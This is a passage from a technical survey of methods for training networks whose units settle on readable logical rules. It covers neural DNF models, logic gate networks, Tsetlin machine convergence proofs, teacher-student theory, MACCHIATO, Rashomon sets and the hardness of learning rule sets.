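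However, gradient grafting measures the error in one network and takes the slopes from another, so a training step may not reduce the error of either. Once the rounded network fits the data, there is also no error left to drive further training, even if the network doesn't contain the target rules. The Rule-based Representation Learner ends in a linear layer that gives each rule a score and adds the scores up, so a rule can help in combination with others without being a target rule.

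### Resets and penalties

Perreault and colleagues kept the plain product and replaced inactive units. They noticed that an unhelpful rule soon goes "dead", meaning that its bias or its weight in the "or" unit falls to 0 and it stops receiving a learning signal. At the end of every epoch, they gave each dead unit a bias of 1 and new random weights. They set its weight in the "or" unit to 0, so the replacement didn't affect the network's output until training changed that weight. With 128 rule units, a single run can test many random starting points.

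The resets improved performance consistently but only slightly. They remove rules that contribute nothing, but a wrong rule can contribute a lot. For example, a reset would not remove the CFRule channel that was stuck at "x1", because its output weight stayed at around 0.5.

Another option is to add a penalty to the error that pushes weights towards certain values. Perreault and colleagues use two. The first is proportional to the total size of all weights. It pulls every weight towards 0 with the same force, which removes stray weights like the 200 in the earlier example but also pulls on weights that should be 1. The second stops units from becoming empty, since an "and" unit with no literals is always on. It applies when the sizes of a unit's weights add up to less than 1, and it equals the square of the shortfall. Weights of 0.3 and −0.2 fall short by 0.5, so the penalty is 0.25. Four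 weights of 0.25 get no penalty, although they are no easier to read.

A penalty can also target whole numbers directly. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) examines networks whose readable weights are −6, 0 and 6 instead of −1, 0 and 1. The penalty on a weight w is |w| × |6 − |w||, which is zero only at −6, 0 and 6 and peaks at 9 midway between them, at −3 and 3. It therefore tends to push weights between 0 and 3 down to 0 and weights between 3 and 6 up to 6.

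The penalty depends only on the weights, not on whether the rule they encode is correct. A unit with 20 inputs has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations of readable weights, and the penalty is zero for all of them. The penalty also makes a rule harder to change. To add a missing literal, training has to move its weight from 0 past 3 while the penalty pushes it back towards 0. A strong penalty early in training could therefore make a unit keep a rule that only reflects its random starting weights.

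### Setting the bias to get "and" or "or"

These networks are called neural DNF models, and their units are closer to ordinary ones than Fu's. Inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, adds a bias β and applies tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Any output above 0 counts as true. The weights determine the bias:

β = δ × (largest |w| − sum of all |w|)

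With δ = 1 the unit behaves like "and", and with δ = −1 it behaves like "or". For weights of 6 and −6 and δ = 1, the bias is 6 − 12 = −6. If x1 is true and x2 is false, the total is 12 − 6 = 6, and tanh(6) is almost exactly 1. If just one literal fails, the weighted inputs cancel, the total is −6 and the answer is no. With δ = −1 the bias is 6, so one true literal is enough for a yes.

According to Perreault and colleagues, these models also require tuning δ during training. Changing δ gradually could help. Suppose a unit has 20 inputs with weights of 0.5, and half of the literals fail. With δ = 1, the total is −9.5, where the slope of tanh is about 0.00000002. With δ = 0.1, the total is −0.95 and the slope is about 0.45. A unit that starts near δ = 0 can therefore learn which inputs matter before the bias turns it into a strict "and". But δ affects only the bias, and the unit is a true "and"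 only if its weights are suitable too.

Whether a hidden unit represents "and" or "or" is partly a matter of interpretation. Since "not (x1 and x2)" is the same as "not x1 or not x2", an "and" unit becomes an "or" unit if the signs of its incoming and outgoing weights are changed and its bias a is replaced with 1 − a. To prevent this, Perreault and colleagues don't allow negative weights in the output layer, so every hidden unit remains an "and" rule. Wang and colleagues put both kinds of unit in each logical layer, because some conditions are very long in one form and short in the other. For example, a condition that joins ten pairs with "and", starting "(x1 or x2) and (x3 or x4)", has 20 literals, but writing it as a set of "and" rules needs 1,024 rules with ten literals each.

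### Units that mix several rules

In neural DNF models, a trained unit can fail to settle on one rule. When δ = 1, the unit's total is the largest weight minus twice the sum of the failed literals' weights, ignoring signs. The unit is therefore on whenever the failed literals' weights add up to less than half the largest weight. If all the weights are equal, any failed literal switches the unit off, but if they are unequal, literals with small enough weights can fail while the unit stays on.

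Baugh and colleagues give the example of a unit with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. Its two heavy literals, "not x1" and "not x5", must always hold. The light literals "not x2", "not x3" and "x4" have a weight of 2 each, so one of them can fail but two can't. In the terms used earlier for M-of-N rules, the unit requires both heavy literals and at least two of the three light ones. The best that rounding can do is to keep all five literals or only the two heavy ones:

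| Light literals that hold (both heavy ones hold) | Number of inputs | Total | Trained unit | Rule with five literals | Rule with two literals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | no | no | yes |
| 0 | 1 | −6 | no | no | yes |

The longer rule is wrong on three of the 32 possible inputs and the shorter one on four. The unit would have a penalty of 24, compared with 0 for either rule, so it could persist only if it fitted the data better than both rules. Baugh and colleagues report that such units are common in trained models despite the penalty.

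Their solution is to split the unit into several rules instead of rounding it. Every literal with at least half of the largest weight goes into every rule. The procedure then looks for the largest groups of lighter literals that can all be false without switching the unit off, and for each group it writes a rule that leaves that group out. Here each group is a single literal, which gives three rules with four literals each. Together they match the original unit on all 32 inputs.

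Splitting greatly reduced the loss from rounding. Baugh and colleagues measured this loss in F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines how many of the true cases a model finds with how many of its positive answers are right. Across ten data sets, rounding with a single threshold lowered F1 by 0.031 to 0.316, while splitting lowered it by 0.003 to 0.043. The threshold did worst on a mushroom data set, where the trained models scored 1, the rounded ones about 0.68 and the split ones 0.97. Splitting was slightly worse than the threshold on only one data set, about types of forest cover.

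The time the method needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs a unit uses, as it does in the search for rules that Towell and Shavlik tried on ordinary networks. The method also works only when inputs are exactly 1 or −1, but the "or" units receive values in between. In one of the paper's examples, an "or" unit has weights of 3.43 and 1.28 on two "and" units with outputs of −0.52 and 0.54. The total is about 0.19, so the unit's answer is yes. If the two outputs become −1 and 1, as they would in a written rule set, the total is −0.87 and the answer is no.

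Splitting can produce rules that are very faithful to the network, but training hasn't driven the unit to any one of them. Someone still has to work out afterwards what the unit does, which the design was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Choosing a gate instead of setting weights

Logic gate networks also avoid intermediate weights, by training each unit to compute one of the 16 possible yes/no functions of two inputs. These functions, called gates, include "and", "or" and "first but not second". *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method. Each unit has 16 trainable scores, which the softmax function turns into positive shares that add up to 1. During training, the unit uses smooth versions of the gates, such as a × b for "and", and outputs the average of all 16, weighted by their shares. After training, the unit keeps only the gate with the largest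 share.

Suppose a unit's shares are 0.6 for "and" and 0.4 for "or". For the inputs 1 and 0, it outputs 0.4 during training but 0 afterwards, when only "and" remains. A second error can arise even if "and" has the entire share. For inputs of 0.6 and 0.6, the smooth "and" gives 0.36, but the real gate gives 1 if both inputs are first rounded to 1. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, credits Youngsung Kim with separating these two sources of rounding loss.

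Yousefi and colleagues put the total loss of accuracy at about 3% and found that it grows with the number of layers. They tested mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In a network trained by the standard method, 49.81% of the units were still about as far from settling on one gate as untrained units.

The paper's remedy is to add random noise to the 16 scores at every step and use only the gate that then has the highest score. A gate with a share of 0.6 is chosen 60% of the time. The choice has no usable slope, so the backward pass uses the slopes of the smooth mixture, much as gradient grafting does. A unit with evenly matched gates now gives inconsistent outputs between steps, so training probably widens the gap between the scores. The paper also offers a mathematical explanation, in which the noise acts approximately like a penalty on solutions where small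 changes to the scores cause large changes in error. This should make the network less sensitive to rounding.

The noise cut the rounding loss by 98%, left no undecided units by the paper's measure, and made training 4.5 times faster overall. This is the clearest success so far in getting units to settle, but the rules they settle on are rather limited. Each gate is easy to read in terms of its two inputs, which are picked at random from the previous layer before training, but a unit in the twelfth layer can depend on up to 4,096 of the original input values. The networks also classified only about 57% of the test images correctly.

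### When to round

Gerlach proves that rounding each unit to a single gate can make a correct network wrong, even if one waits until every unit has nearly settled on its gate. A version of the proof with specific numbers uses 1,000 units, each with two possible gates, "always 0" and "always 1". The network adds up their outputs and divides by 10, and the correct answer is 1. If every unit gives a share of 0.99 to "always 0" and 0.01 to "always 1", each outputs 0.01, the sum is 10 and the network's answer is exactly right. Rounding sets every unit to "always 0", which changes the answer to 0.

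With 10,000 units and shares of 0.999 and 0.001, rounding does just as much damage, even though each unit is closer to a definite choice. Switching any ten units to "always 1" would give a perfect rounded network, but rounding each unit separately can't produce it. Whether rounding is safe therefore depends on the whole network. The example is artificial, but the 200 stray weights caused trouble for the same reason.

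Gerlach also tested this on trained networks by fixing one gate at a time and measuring how the error changed. How undecided a unit was predicted this change poorly, with rank correlations between 0.02 and 0.45 depending on the layer and network. Multiplying the change in the unit's output by the slope of the error with respect to that output predicted it better, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.99.

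However, the better guide made little difference to the final result. In one type of network, rounding at the end of training gave 64.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Fixing each gate when the guide predicted a benefit gave 66.3%, and fixing all gates at once, two-thirds of the way through training, gave 66.4%. Gerlach concludes that the network benefits mainly from continuing to train with exact gates, and that the order in which they become exact matters less.

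Perreault and colleagues round the weights one at a time after training, starting with the output layer and the largest weights. For each weight, they compare the error when it is set to 0 with the error when it is set to 1 or −1, and keep the better value. Then they briefly retrain the biases and delete weights that don't reduce the error. On average, this raised F1 by about one percentage point compared with using a fixed threshold. The method is slow because every weight requires a pass through the training data, and it can miss good combinations because they don't revise earlier choices during rounding.

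All these measurements compare a rounded network with either its unrounded version or the labels, so even a rounding loss of zero shows fidelity at most, not recovery.

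## What has been proved about reaching the right rule

A full guarantee that training takes each unit to a target rule would have to establish seven things:

- Some setting of the units expresses the target rules.
- The data identify these rules, so that no other rule set fits equally well.
- Training reaches them from the starting point it actually uses.
- Units that have reached them stay there.
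- Rounding the trained values does no harm.
- A stated number of examples is enough.
- The result tolerates some wrong labels.

Fu's theorems for CFRule show that suitable weights exist and that exact weights mostly stay in place. They leave most of the list unproved. Nobody seems to have proved the whole list for any one system. The closest results are for methods that don't use gradient descent.

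### Tsetlin machines

A Tsetlin machine learns a set of "and" rules, called clauses, by moving counters up and down. For each clause, every literal has its own counter, a Tsetlin automaton, with 2N positions. The clause includes the literal when the counter is in the upper half and leaves it out otherwise. Each clause is therefore an explicit rule throughout training and needs no rounding.

In a machine with one clause, each training example moves the counters as follows:

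- If the label is yes and the clause holds, each true literal moves a step towards inclusion with probability (s − 1)/s, and each false literal moves a step towards exclusion with probability 1/s.
- If the label is yes and the clause fails, every literal moves a step towards exclusion with probability 1/s.
- If the label is no and the clause holds, every false literal moves a step towards inclusion.
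- If the label is no and the clause fails, nothing moves.

The user chooses s, which must be greater than 1. Larger values lead to longer rules.

*On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the IDENTITY- and NOT Operators* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2020) proves in two steps that a Tsetlin machine reaches the right rule in the smallest possible case, where there is one input x and the target rule is "x".

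The first step is to show that "not x" is eventually excluded for good. When the label is yes, x is true and "not x" is false, so the counter for "not x" can only move towards exclusion, whether or not the clause holds. When the label is no, "not x" is true, and these examples move only the counters of false literals. The counter for "not x" therefore never moves towards inclusion.

After that, the clause is either "x" or empty, and an empty clause counts as true during training. Positive examples move the counter for x towards inclusion. Negative examples do the same while the clause is empty, but have no effect once it is "x". So x enters the clause and can't leave.

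The proof works from any starting position and requires only that positive examples occur. It also rules out every wrong final state, which Fu's stability theorem does not do. Zhang and colleagues state the result for infinite training, but learning is quick in this case. If s is 4, half the examples are positive, N is 100 and both literals start excluded, x enters the clause after an average of at most about 115 examples.

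With two inputs, there are more combinations to rule out. *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the AND and the OR* (2021) proves that the machine converges almost surely (with probability 1) to reproducing "x1 and x2" and "x1 or x2". *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the XOR Operator* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves the same for exclusive-or with two clauses.

Exclusive-or is closer to Fu's problem, because the two clauses have to learn different rules. With only the feedback described above, both could end up as "x1 and not x2". Larger machines therefore have another setting, T, which makes feedback on an example rarer as more clauses get it right. This leaves the remaining clauses free to learn a different pattern. In CFRule, only the shared error pushes the channels toward different rules, and Fu did not prove whether this is enough.

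The result for "or" doesn't guarantee that a machine will recover the original rules. "x1 or x2" is the same function as "x1, or x2 and not x1", so even perfect data can't identify the rules "x1" and "x2", and a machine that reproduces the function may have found either version.

More recently, Zhang et al., in *Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines Under Noise-Free and Noisy Training Conditions*, extended the analysis from two inputs to any number. They found that the machines still converge almost surely when some inputs are irrelevant, and that wrong labels prevent exact convergence but still allow efficient learning.

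### How much wrong labels matter

The one-input case shows roughly how exact s has to be. Suppose x is true in half the examples and a fixed share e of all labels is wrong. The conditions Zhang and colleagues derived in 2020 then simplify to 1/(1 − e) < s < 1/e. With 10% wrong labels, s can be anywhere between 1.11 and 10. With 40%, it has to be between 1.67 and 2.5, and with 50% no value works.

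The proof for noisy labels lets N grow without limit. With a fixed N, wrong labels occasionally push a literal's counter across the middle. For example, with 40% wrong labels, s = 2 and a clause that already contains x, "not x" would be in the clause about 2% of the time if N is 10, and practically never if N is 100. So the lack of exact convergence is a fairly small problem, at least here, and a user can reduce it by making the counters longer.

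A demonstration in *torchtsetlin* (2026), a paper on a software library, supports the same conclusion. The training data are 5,000 examples of exclusive-or with 12 inputs, only two of which matter, and 40% of the labels are wrong. The demonstration prints the trained machine's first two rules, "x0 and not x1" and "x1 and not x0", which are correct. The machine has 20 clauses, so this doesn't establish that every clause settled on a target rule.

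### A proof for rules of any length, at a price

Long rules are hard to analyse because the feedback to each literal depends on whether the whole clause holds, and therefore on all the other literals. Belaid, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines*, avoid this by changing the method. In their variant, Probabilistic Concept Learning, every example moves every counter, and the direction depends only on the label, the literal's own value and a probability p:

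| Label | Literal | Chance of a step towards inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| yes | true | p |
| yes | false | 0 |
| no | true | 1 − p |
| no | false | p |

They claim that a single clause almost surely converges to any target "and" rule if p is between 0.5 and 1 and training uses all 2ⁿ possible inputs. In the proof, they count how often each kind of literal moves towards inclusion or exclusion. For example, if there are three inputs, the target rule is "x1 and not x2" and p is 0.75, then x1 and "not x2" move towards inclusion 62.5% of the time, "not x1" and x2 do so 31% of the time, and x3 and "not x3" do so 47% of the time. The literals in the rule therefore move towards inclusion more often than not, and all the others move towards exclusion more often than not.

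This doesn't quite prove convergence. A counter that takes 47% of its steps in the wrong direction will keep returning to the wrong half, however long training lasts. With N = 10, the formulas imply that x3 is in the clause about 22% of the time. With N = 100, this falls to a few times in a million, so the claim is nearly true for short rules and long counters. But for a target with ten literals, the counter for an irrelevant literal moves the right way only 50.01% of the time, and N would have to be about 9,400 to keep that literal out of the clause 99% of the time.

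Belaid and colleagues tested the method on 100 random targets over eight inputs. With p = 0.75, it found all of them by the 1,000th pass through the 256 possible inputs. It mostly failed when p was below 0.5, and did worse again at p = 1, as the theory predicts.

The greater difficulty is in learning a set of rules, because the clauses don't affect each other's feedback and so nothing makes them settle on different rules. In exclusive-or, each literal is true in half of the positive examples and half of the negative ones. The chance of a step towards exclusion is then (3 − p)/4, which is above one half for every p below 1, so every clause would tend to become empty. Treating the literals separately makes the proof easy but removes what a machine needs to learn more than one rule.

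The original Tsetlin machine thus has the better guarantee. When there is a single rule and no label noise, the guarantee covers everything on the list except the number of examples needed.

### Students that copy a teacher

For gradient descent, the closest results come from teacher–student experiments. A network with fixed, known hidden weights, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second network, the student, learns from these examples. If the student recovers the teacher, each teacher unit's weights reappear in some student unit.

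*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) proves that this can happen when the inputs are independent and follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular to each other. Training starts from random weights and uses stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few examples at a time. With high probability, each teacher unit that the student learns is matched by its own student unit, whose direction converges to the teacher unit's and whose squared length converges to that unit's strength. Some student units match no teacher unit.

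The theorem also predicts which student unit will learn which teacher unit. The student network tends to learn strong teacher units first, as well as those that one of its own units already resembles at the start. In Fu's simulation, channel 3, which learned the most common rule, also finished well before the others. The theorem is the kind of result Fu wanted, though it is about weight vectors rather than rules.

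Guarantees that training reaches the right rule usually depend on special conditions. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher* (2026) lists several earlier results. Brutzkus and Globerson (2017) assumed Gaussian inputs and hidden units that each receive a separate part of the input, and Soltanolkotabi (2017) considered a single ReLU unit. Xu and Du (2023) found that extra student units can slow training when the teacher has only one unit.

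A small change in the assumptions can make a guarantee fail. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, also assumed Gaussian inputs and perpendicular teacher vectors, but their student networks used ReLU and had as many units as the teacher. They proved that networks with 6 to 20 units have bad local minima, which they call spurious.

Their proof relies on a computer. They ran gradient descent until it got stuck, then checked that the slope at that point is almost zero, that the error curves upwards in every direction by at least a certain amount, and that this curvature can't change quickly nearby. Together these facts mean that a true local minimum lies within a small distance of that point. In their experiments, training reached such minima quite often, and more often in larger networks.

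Safran and Shamir also found that adding a few extra units made bad minima much rarer. Fu's advice to use the fewest channels that fit the data may therefore make the rules harder to find.

Extra units don't remove the problem completely. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) proves that ReLU students with any number of units from three up can have a spurious minimum in a two-dimensional problem. The proof splits one stuck unit into several that point in the same direction and share its output weight, which leaves the student stuck. This shows that such minima exist, but not that training from random weights often ends in one.

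*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) groups the bad minima of ReLU networks, where failed students end up, by how many student units point the opposite way from a teacher unit. Each group has its own level of error. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) counts a student as successful only if its error falls below 10⁻¹⁸. The share of successful students depends on the number and arrangement of the teacher's units, so a guarantee for one set of rules might not hold for another.

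### Perfect students with different units

Even a student with no error may not match its teacher unit for unit. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) trains a student with three hidden units on a teacher with two. One student unit matched a teacher unit exactly. The other two both learned the remaining teacher unit's input weight of about 3 and split its output weight of 10 into 6.62 and 3.38. This would be fairly harmless in a network of rules, because someone reading the units would find the same rule twice, but the output weights would no longer give the rule's confidence.

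In other networks, the student's units can differ from the teacher's even when their outputs match. One example is a network that squares each hidden unit's weighted sum and adds the results. If the teacher's two units are x1 and x2, the output is x1² + x2². A student with the units (x1 + x2)/√2 and (x1 − x2)/√2 gives the same output on every input, but each of its units mixes the teacher's two.

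*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) finds that training such networks reaches the best possible solution if the student is wide enough. However, the result is about the matrix WWᵀ, where W contains the hidden weights. This matrix determines the network's output but is the same for both sets of units in the example. A guarantee that training finds the best function can therefore leave the hidden units undetermined.

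### Why a copied weight vector isn't a rule

Suppose a student does match its teacher unit for unit. There are still several reasons why this wouldn't amount to recovering rules.

The teacher's weights may not be readable as a rule. A perfect copy of the earlier unit with weights 1, 9 and 9.5 would be as misleading as the original. The student's weights also only approach the teacher's, so applying the theorem would require showing that rounding them is safe.

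The theorems also concern Gaussian inputs rather than the yes/no inputs that matter here. Gaussian inputs take a continuous range of values, so they can reveal small differences between weight vectors that yes/no inputs sometimes can't. If the labels are yes/no as well, no amount of data can distinguish the weights 1, 9 and 9.5 from 1, 1 and 1, since both units compute "at least 2 of 3".

In some of the networks, a single unit can't express a rule as simple as "x1 and x2". Safran and Shamir's units have the form max(0, w·x), without a bias. Suppose the inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false. To output 0 when only x1 is true, the unit needs a weight of 0 or less on x1, and the same goes for x2. But then it also outputs 0 when both are true.

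The 2025 theorem about stochastic gradient descent measures agreement by the squared overlap between two directions, so a student unit can count as matching its teacher even if it points the opposite way. The activation functions in that paper give the same output for both directions, but in a rule, reversing the direction would change "x1" to "not x1".

A useful theorem for Fu's question would therefore have to combine the unit-by-unit matching of the 2025 result with yes/no inputs, units that can express "and", and a teacher made of rules.

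### MACCHIATO: finding the rules first

Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, avoid these difficulties by not using gradient descent to find the rules. Their method, MACCHIATO, learns a logic circuit from examples and then translates it into a ReLU network. It relies on ESPRESSO, an established program that finds short rule sets for a table of yes/no inputs and answers. ESPRESSO becomes very slow when there are many inputs, so MACCHIATO gives it only a few at a time:

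1. Start with a predictor that always answers no.
2. Mark every training example that the predictor gets wrong.
3. For each input, find pairs of examples that differ only in that input, and calculate how often just one of the two has a mark. This is the input's estimated influence.
4. Select the K inputs with the highest influence.
5. Group the examples that agree on these K inputs and decide by majority whether each group counts as wrong. Leave ties open.
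6. Use ESPRESSO to find a rule set that covers the wrong groups.
7. Reverse the predictor's answer wherever this rule set holds, then return to step 2.

Reversing an answer is equivalent to taking the exclusive-or of the old predictor and the correction. The final circuit joins "and" rules with "or" within each stage, and joins the stages with exclusive-or.

The translation into a network is exact for yes/no inputs. For an "and" rule with r literals, of which a are true, the network computes max(0, a − r + 1) − max(0, a − r). For an "or" of rules, of which k hold, it computes max(0, k) − max(0, k − 1), so if three rules hold, the result is 3 − 2 = 1. A similar but longer formula handles exclusive-or. The finished network has five layers after the input.

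Ghoukasian and Kratsios claim only that small groups of neurons compute known logical operations, not that each neuron has a meaning of its own. They could perhaps claim more for "and" rules. Since a never exceeds r, the second of the two units always outputs 0 on yes/no inputs, and the first computes the rule alone. The caveat matters more for the units for "or" and exclusive-or, which count how many conditions hold and make sense only together.

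### What the error bound requires

MACCHIATO also comes with a bound on its error. Let B be the number of inputs, T the number of examples and m the maximum number of stages. With high probability, the share of all possible inputs that the circuit gets wrong is at most

C √( m (2^S + S ln(eB/S) + ln(m/δ)) / T ).

Here S is the largest number of inputs that the remaining errors depend on at any stage, δ is part of the allowed probability of failure, and C is an unspecified constant. The bound depends on several conditions:

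- The examples are a uniform random sample of all possible inputs, with correct labels.
- Each stage uses new examples, although the practical version of the method reuses them.
- The estimated influences are close to the true ones at every stage.
- The inputs that should be selected stand out clearly from the rest.
- At every stage, the remaining errors depend on at most K inputs.

At the first stage the predictor always answers no, so its errors are the cases where the right answer is yes. The last condition therefore restricts this bound to targets that depend on at most K inputs in total, which a single stage could learn from enough data. A more general theorem in the same paper allows other targets but adds a term for what K inputs can't capture.

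A separate theorem covers how many examples are enough to make the influence estimates accurate. It assumes that the learner gets pairs of examples that differ in only one input. In ordinary data such pairs occur only by chance, and they are rare when there are many inputs. With 23 inputs, 4,000 random examples would contain only about one such pair per input on average.

The bound is also loose. With one stage, 15 inputs, S = 8, 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a constant of 1, it allows an error of 52%, which is no better than guessing. Lowering that to 5% would take about 109,000 examples, more than three times the number of possible inputs. But unlike the Tsetlin results, the bound relates the number of examples to the error.

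### Experiments with MACCHIATO

Ghoukasian and Kratsios tested the method on random yes/no functions that depend on only some of the inputs. They compared it with ReLU networks of the same depth and width trained with Adam, a common form of gradient descent. The table shows seven of their eleven setups, with accuracies averaged over 20 runs.

| Inputs | Inputs that matter | K | Training examples | MACCHIATO | Trained ReLU network |
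|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 4 | 1,000 | 84.8% | 100% |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 76.3% | 99.8% |
| 23 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 60.7% | 93.2% |
| 15 | 8 | 6 | 500 | 69.1% | 62.5% |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 1,000 | 99.3% | 72.7% |
| 20 | 15 | 10 | 32,768 | 60.6% | 57.7% |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | All 1,048,576 | 91.8% | 100% |

The trained network was more accurate in seven of the eleven setups. MACCHIATO did best by far when K was 8 and exactly eight inputs mattered, which was also the only setup where K was large enough for the bound to apply. In the last row, the method was given every possible input with its correct label and still got 8% wrong, because six inputs at a time weren't enough. It took about 14 minutes, while the ordinary network took eight seconds.

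MACCHIATO compares better with ESPRESSO on its own. For the problem with 23 inputs, ESPRESSO was perfectly accurate but took almost ten minutes, while MACCHIATO took about one second. When the training data contained every combination of 20 or 21 inputs, ESPRESSO didn't finish within three hours.

All these figures measure predictions, and the paper doesn't test whether the circuits contain the target rules. The circuits may well not contain them, because later stages correct earlier ones. For example, if the target is "x1 and not x2", one stage could produce "x1" and the next could correct it with "x1 and x2". The circuit would then be right on every input, but neither of its rules would be the target rule.

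### Giving up gradient descent

Without gradient descent, vanishing slopes and weights that stop halfway are not a concern. MACCHIATO's rules are exact from the start, so the network's output matches theirs on every yes/no input. This guarantees fidelity, in the sense used earlier, but not recovery. Ghoukasian and Kratsios themselves distinguish whether the translation is exact from whether the circuit is right.

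The method gives up some accuracy, as the experiments showed, and some flexibility. It handles only yes/no inputs and answers, and its designers don't yet know what should replace "and", "or" and exclusive-or for continuous quantities. They suggest using the finished network as a starting point for ordinary training, but this could destroy the match between units and rules.

MACCHIATO also differs somewhat from what Fu asked about. Its hidden units never settle on rules, because the rules exist before the units do, and the circuit can already make every prediction without the network. Tsetlin machines are closer to Fu's idea, since each clause starts without a rule and reaches one through feedback from examples. Their convergence proofs are therefore better evidence that trained parts can settle on target rules, even though those parts are counters rather than neurons with weights.

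## What has been proved to stand in the way

Even if every unit had the right formula and rounding did no harm, training could still fail to find the target rules for two reasons. Several rule sets may fit the data equally well, so the data can't identify the target rules. Even when only the target rules fit, gradient descent may be unable to find them in a reasonable time.

### Rule sets that no data can tell apart

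The earlier function, "the three inputs are not all equal", has two rule sets with no rule in common. The table shows which rule in each set covers each of the six input combinations for which the answer is yes.

| x1, x2, x3 | Rule in one set | Rule in the other set |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | x1 and not x2 | x1 and not x3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | x2 and not x3 | x1 and not x3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | x2 and not x3 | x2 and not x1 |
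| 0, 1, 1 | x3 and not x1 | x2 and not x1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | x3 and not x1 | x3 and not x2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | x1 and not x2 | x3 and not x2 |

Both sets have three rules with two literals each, so a preference for short rules doesn't favor either. Swapping the names of x1 and x2 turns one set into the other, so training that starts from random weights and treats all inputs alike is equally likely to end at either set. Even a network that always found one of the two would recover the target rules only half the time. A fourth unit makes this worse by adding three more solutions, such as "x1 and not x3, or x2 and not x3, or x3 and not x1, or x3 and not x2".

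These cases do not arise if no input appears plain in one rule and negated in another. Suppose the target is "x1 and x2, or x3". If only x1 and x2 are true, the answer is yes, and making either one false changes it to no. Any correct rule set must then have a rule that contains both x1 and x2. The only literals this rule could add are negations such as "not x3", which make it longer. The same argument applies to every rule in the target, so there is only one shortest rule set. The three rules in Fu's simulation meet this condition.

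### Nearly equal rule sets

Other rule sets give different answers, but so rarely that a limited sample may not separate them. Suppose the target is "x1 and x2", x1 is true half the time, and x3 equals x2 in 95% of cases, whether or not x1 is true. The rule "x1 and x3" then gives a wrong answer in only 2.5% of cases. A sample of 100 examples has about an 8% chance of including none of these cases.

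Researchers call the collection of almost equally accurate models a Rashomon set. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) traces the name to an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman and notes that neural networks have such sets too. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) describes how to compute every rule list within a given tolerance of the best one. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) does something similar for rule sets, searching a stock of candidate rules for every combination whose score is within a chosen limit.

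These collections can be very large. Adding a ten-literal rule to a correct rule set changes the answer on at most one input in 1,024. With 20 input variables, there are about 189 million such rules, so an error tolerance of 0.1% admits that many incorrect rule sets.

A large Rashomon set makes it more likely that some simple model is also accurate, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* treats it as an opportunity to choose a model with other desirable properties. But it is a problem if the aim is to recover the rules that generated the labels, because an accurate and readable rule set is then weak evidence that its rules are the right ones.

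### Counting rule sets against labels

Over 20 inputs there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible "and" rules. Three different rules can be chosen in about 2^92.5 ways, so identifying one set takes about 92.5 bits of information. A yes/no label carries at most one bit, so 100 labels carry at most 100 bits, only slightly more than needed.

Most labels give far less than one bit of information about which rule set is correct. A typical rule among the 3.5 billion possible ones has about 13 literals and holds for only about one input in 10,000, so a "no" label excludes less than 0.1% of the possible rule sets.

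If each rule may have at most three literals, there are only 9,920 possible rules and about 2^37 sets of three rules. The table compares the two cases, using the fact that a rule set that is wrong on a share e of all inputs fits n random examples with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Multiplying this probability by the number of rule sets gives an upper limit on the chance that any set this inaccurate fits all n examples.

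| | Rules of any length | At most three literals per rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of three rules | About 2^92.5 | About 2^37 |
| Largest error that a set fitting 100 examples could have, with 95% confidence | 49% | 25% |
| Examples needed to lower this to 5% | About 1,310 | About 560 |

These are worst-case figures, and Fu's networks did much better with 100 examples. Still, without a limit on rule length, a perfect fit to 100 examples guarantees almost nothing. The restriction to short rules supplies about 55 bits of information, more than half of what the labels could supply at most. In the networks described earlier, the preference for short rules comes from the number of units, the penalty on large weights and the threshold for reading off rules, so these settings strongly influence which rules are chosen.

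The preference for short rules can also be wrong. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) shows that when every input combination is equally likely, dropping all rules with more than l literals from a set of s rules changes at most a fraction s/2^l of the answers. For 20 rules and a limit of ten literals, that is at most 2%. The long rules can therefore be ignored if only predictions matter, but anyone trying to recover the target rules would miss the long ones completely and see little sign of it in the error.

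### When finding the rules is harder than predicting

Even if the data identify the target, a computer still has to find it. Computer scientists usually ask whether a method runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs.

Proper learning requires the result to have the same form as the target, so a learner that sees examples from three "and" rules must return three "and" rules. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every set of k rules, for any fixed k of three or more, unless RP = NP. This would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large family of hard problems, which few computer scientists believe. The theorem covers the worst case over targets and input distributions, so it doesn't exclude success on uniformly random inputs. But it applies to any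 polynomial-time training method, including one for a network with exactly three channels.

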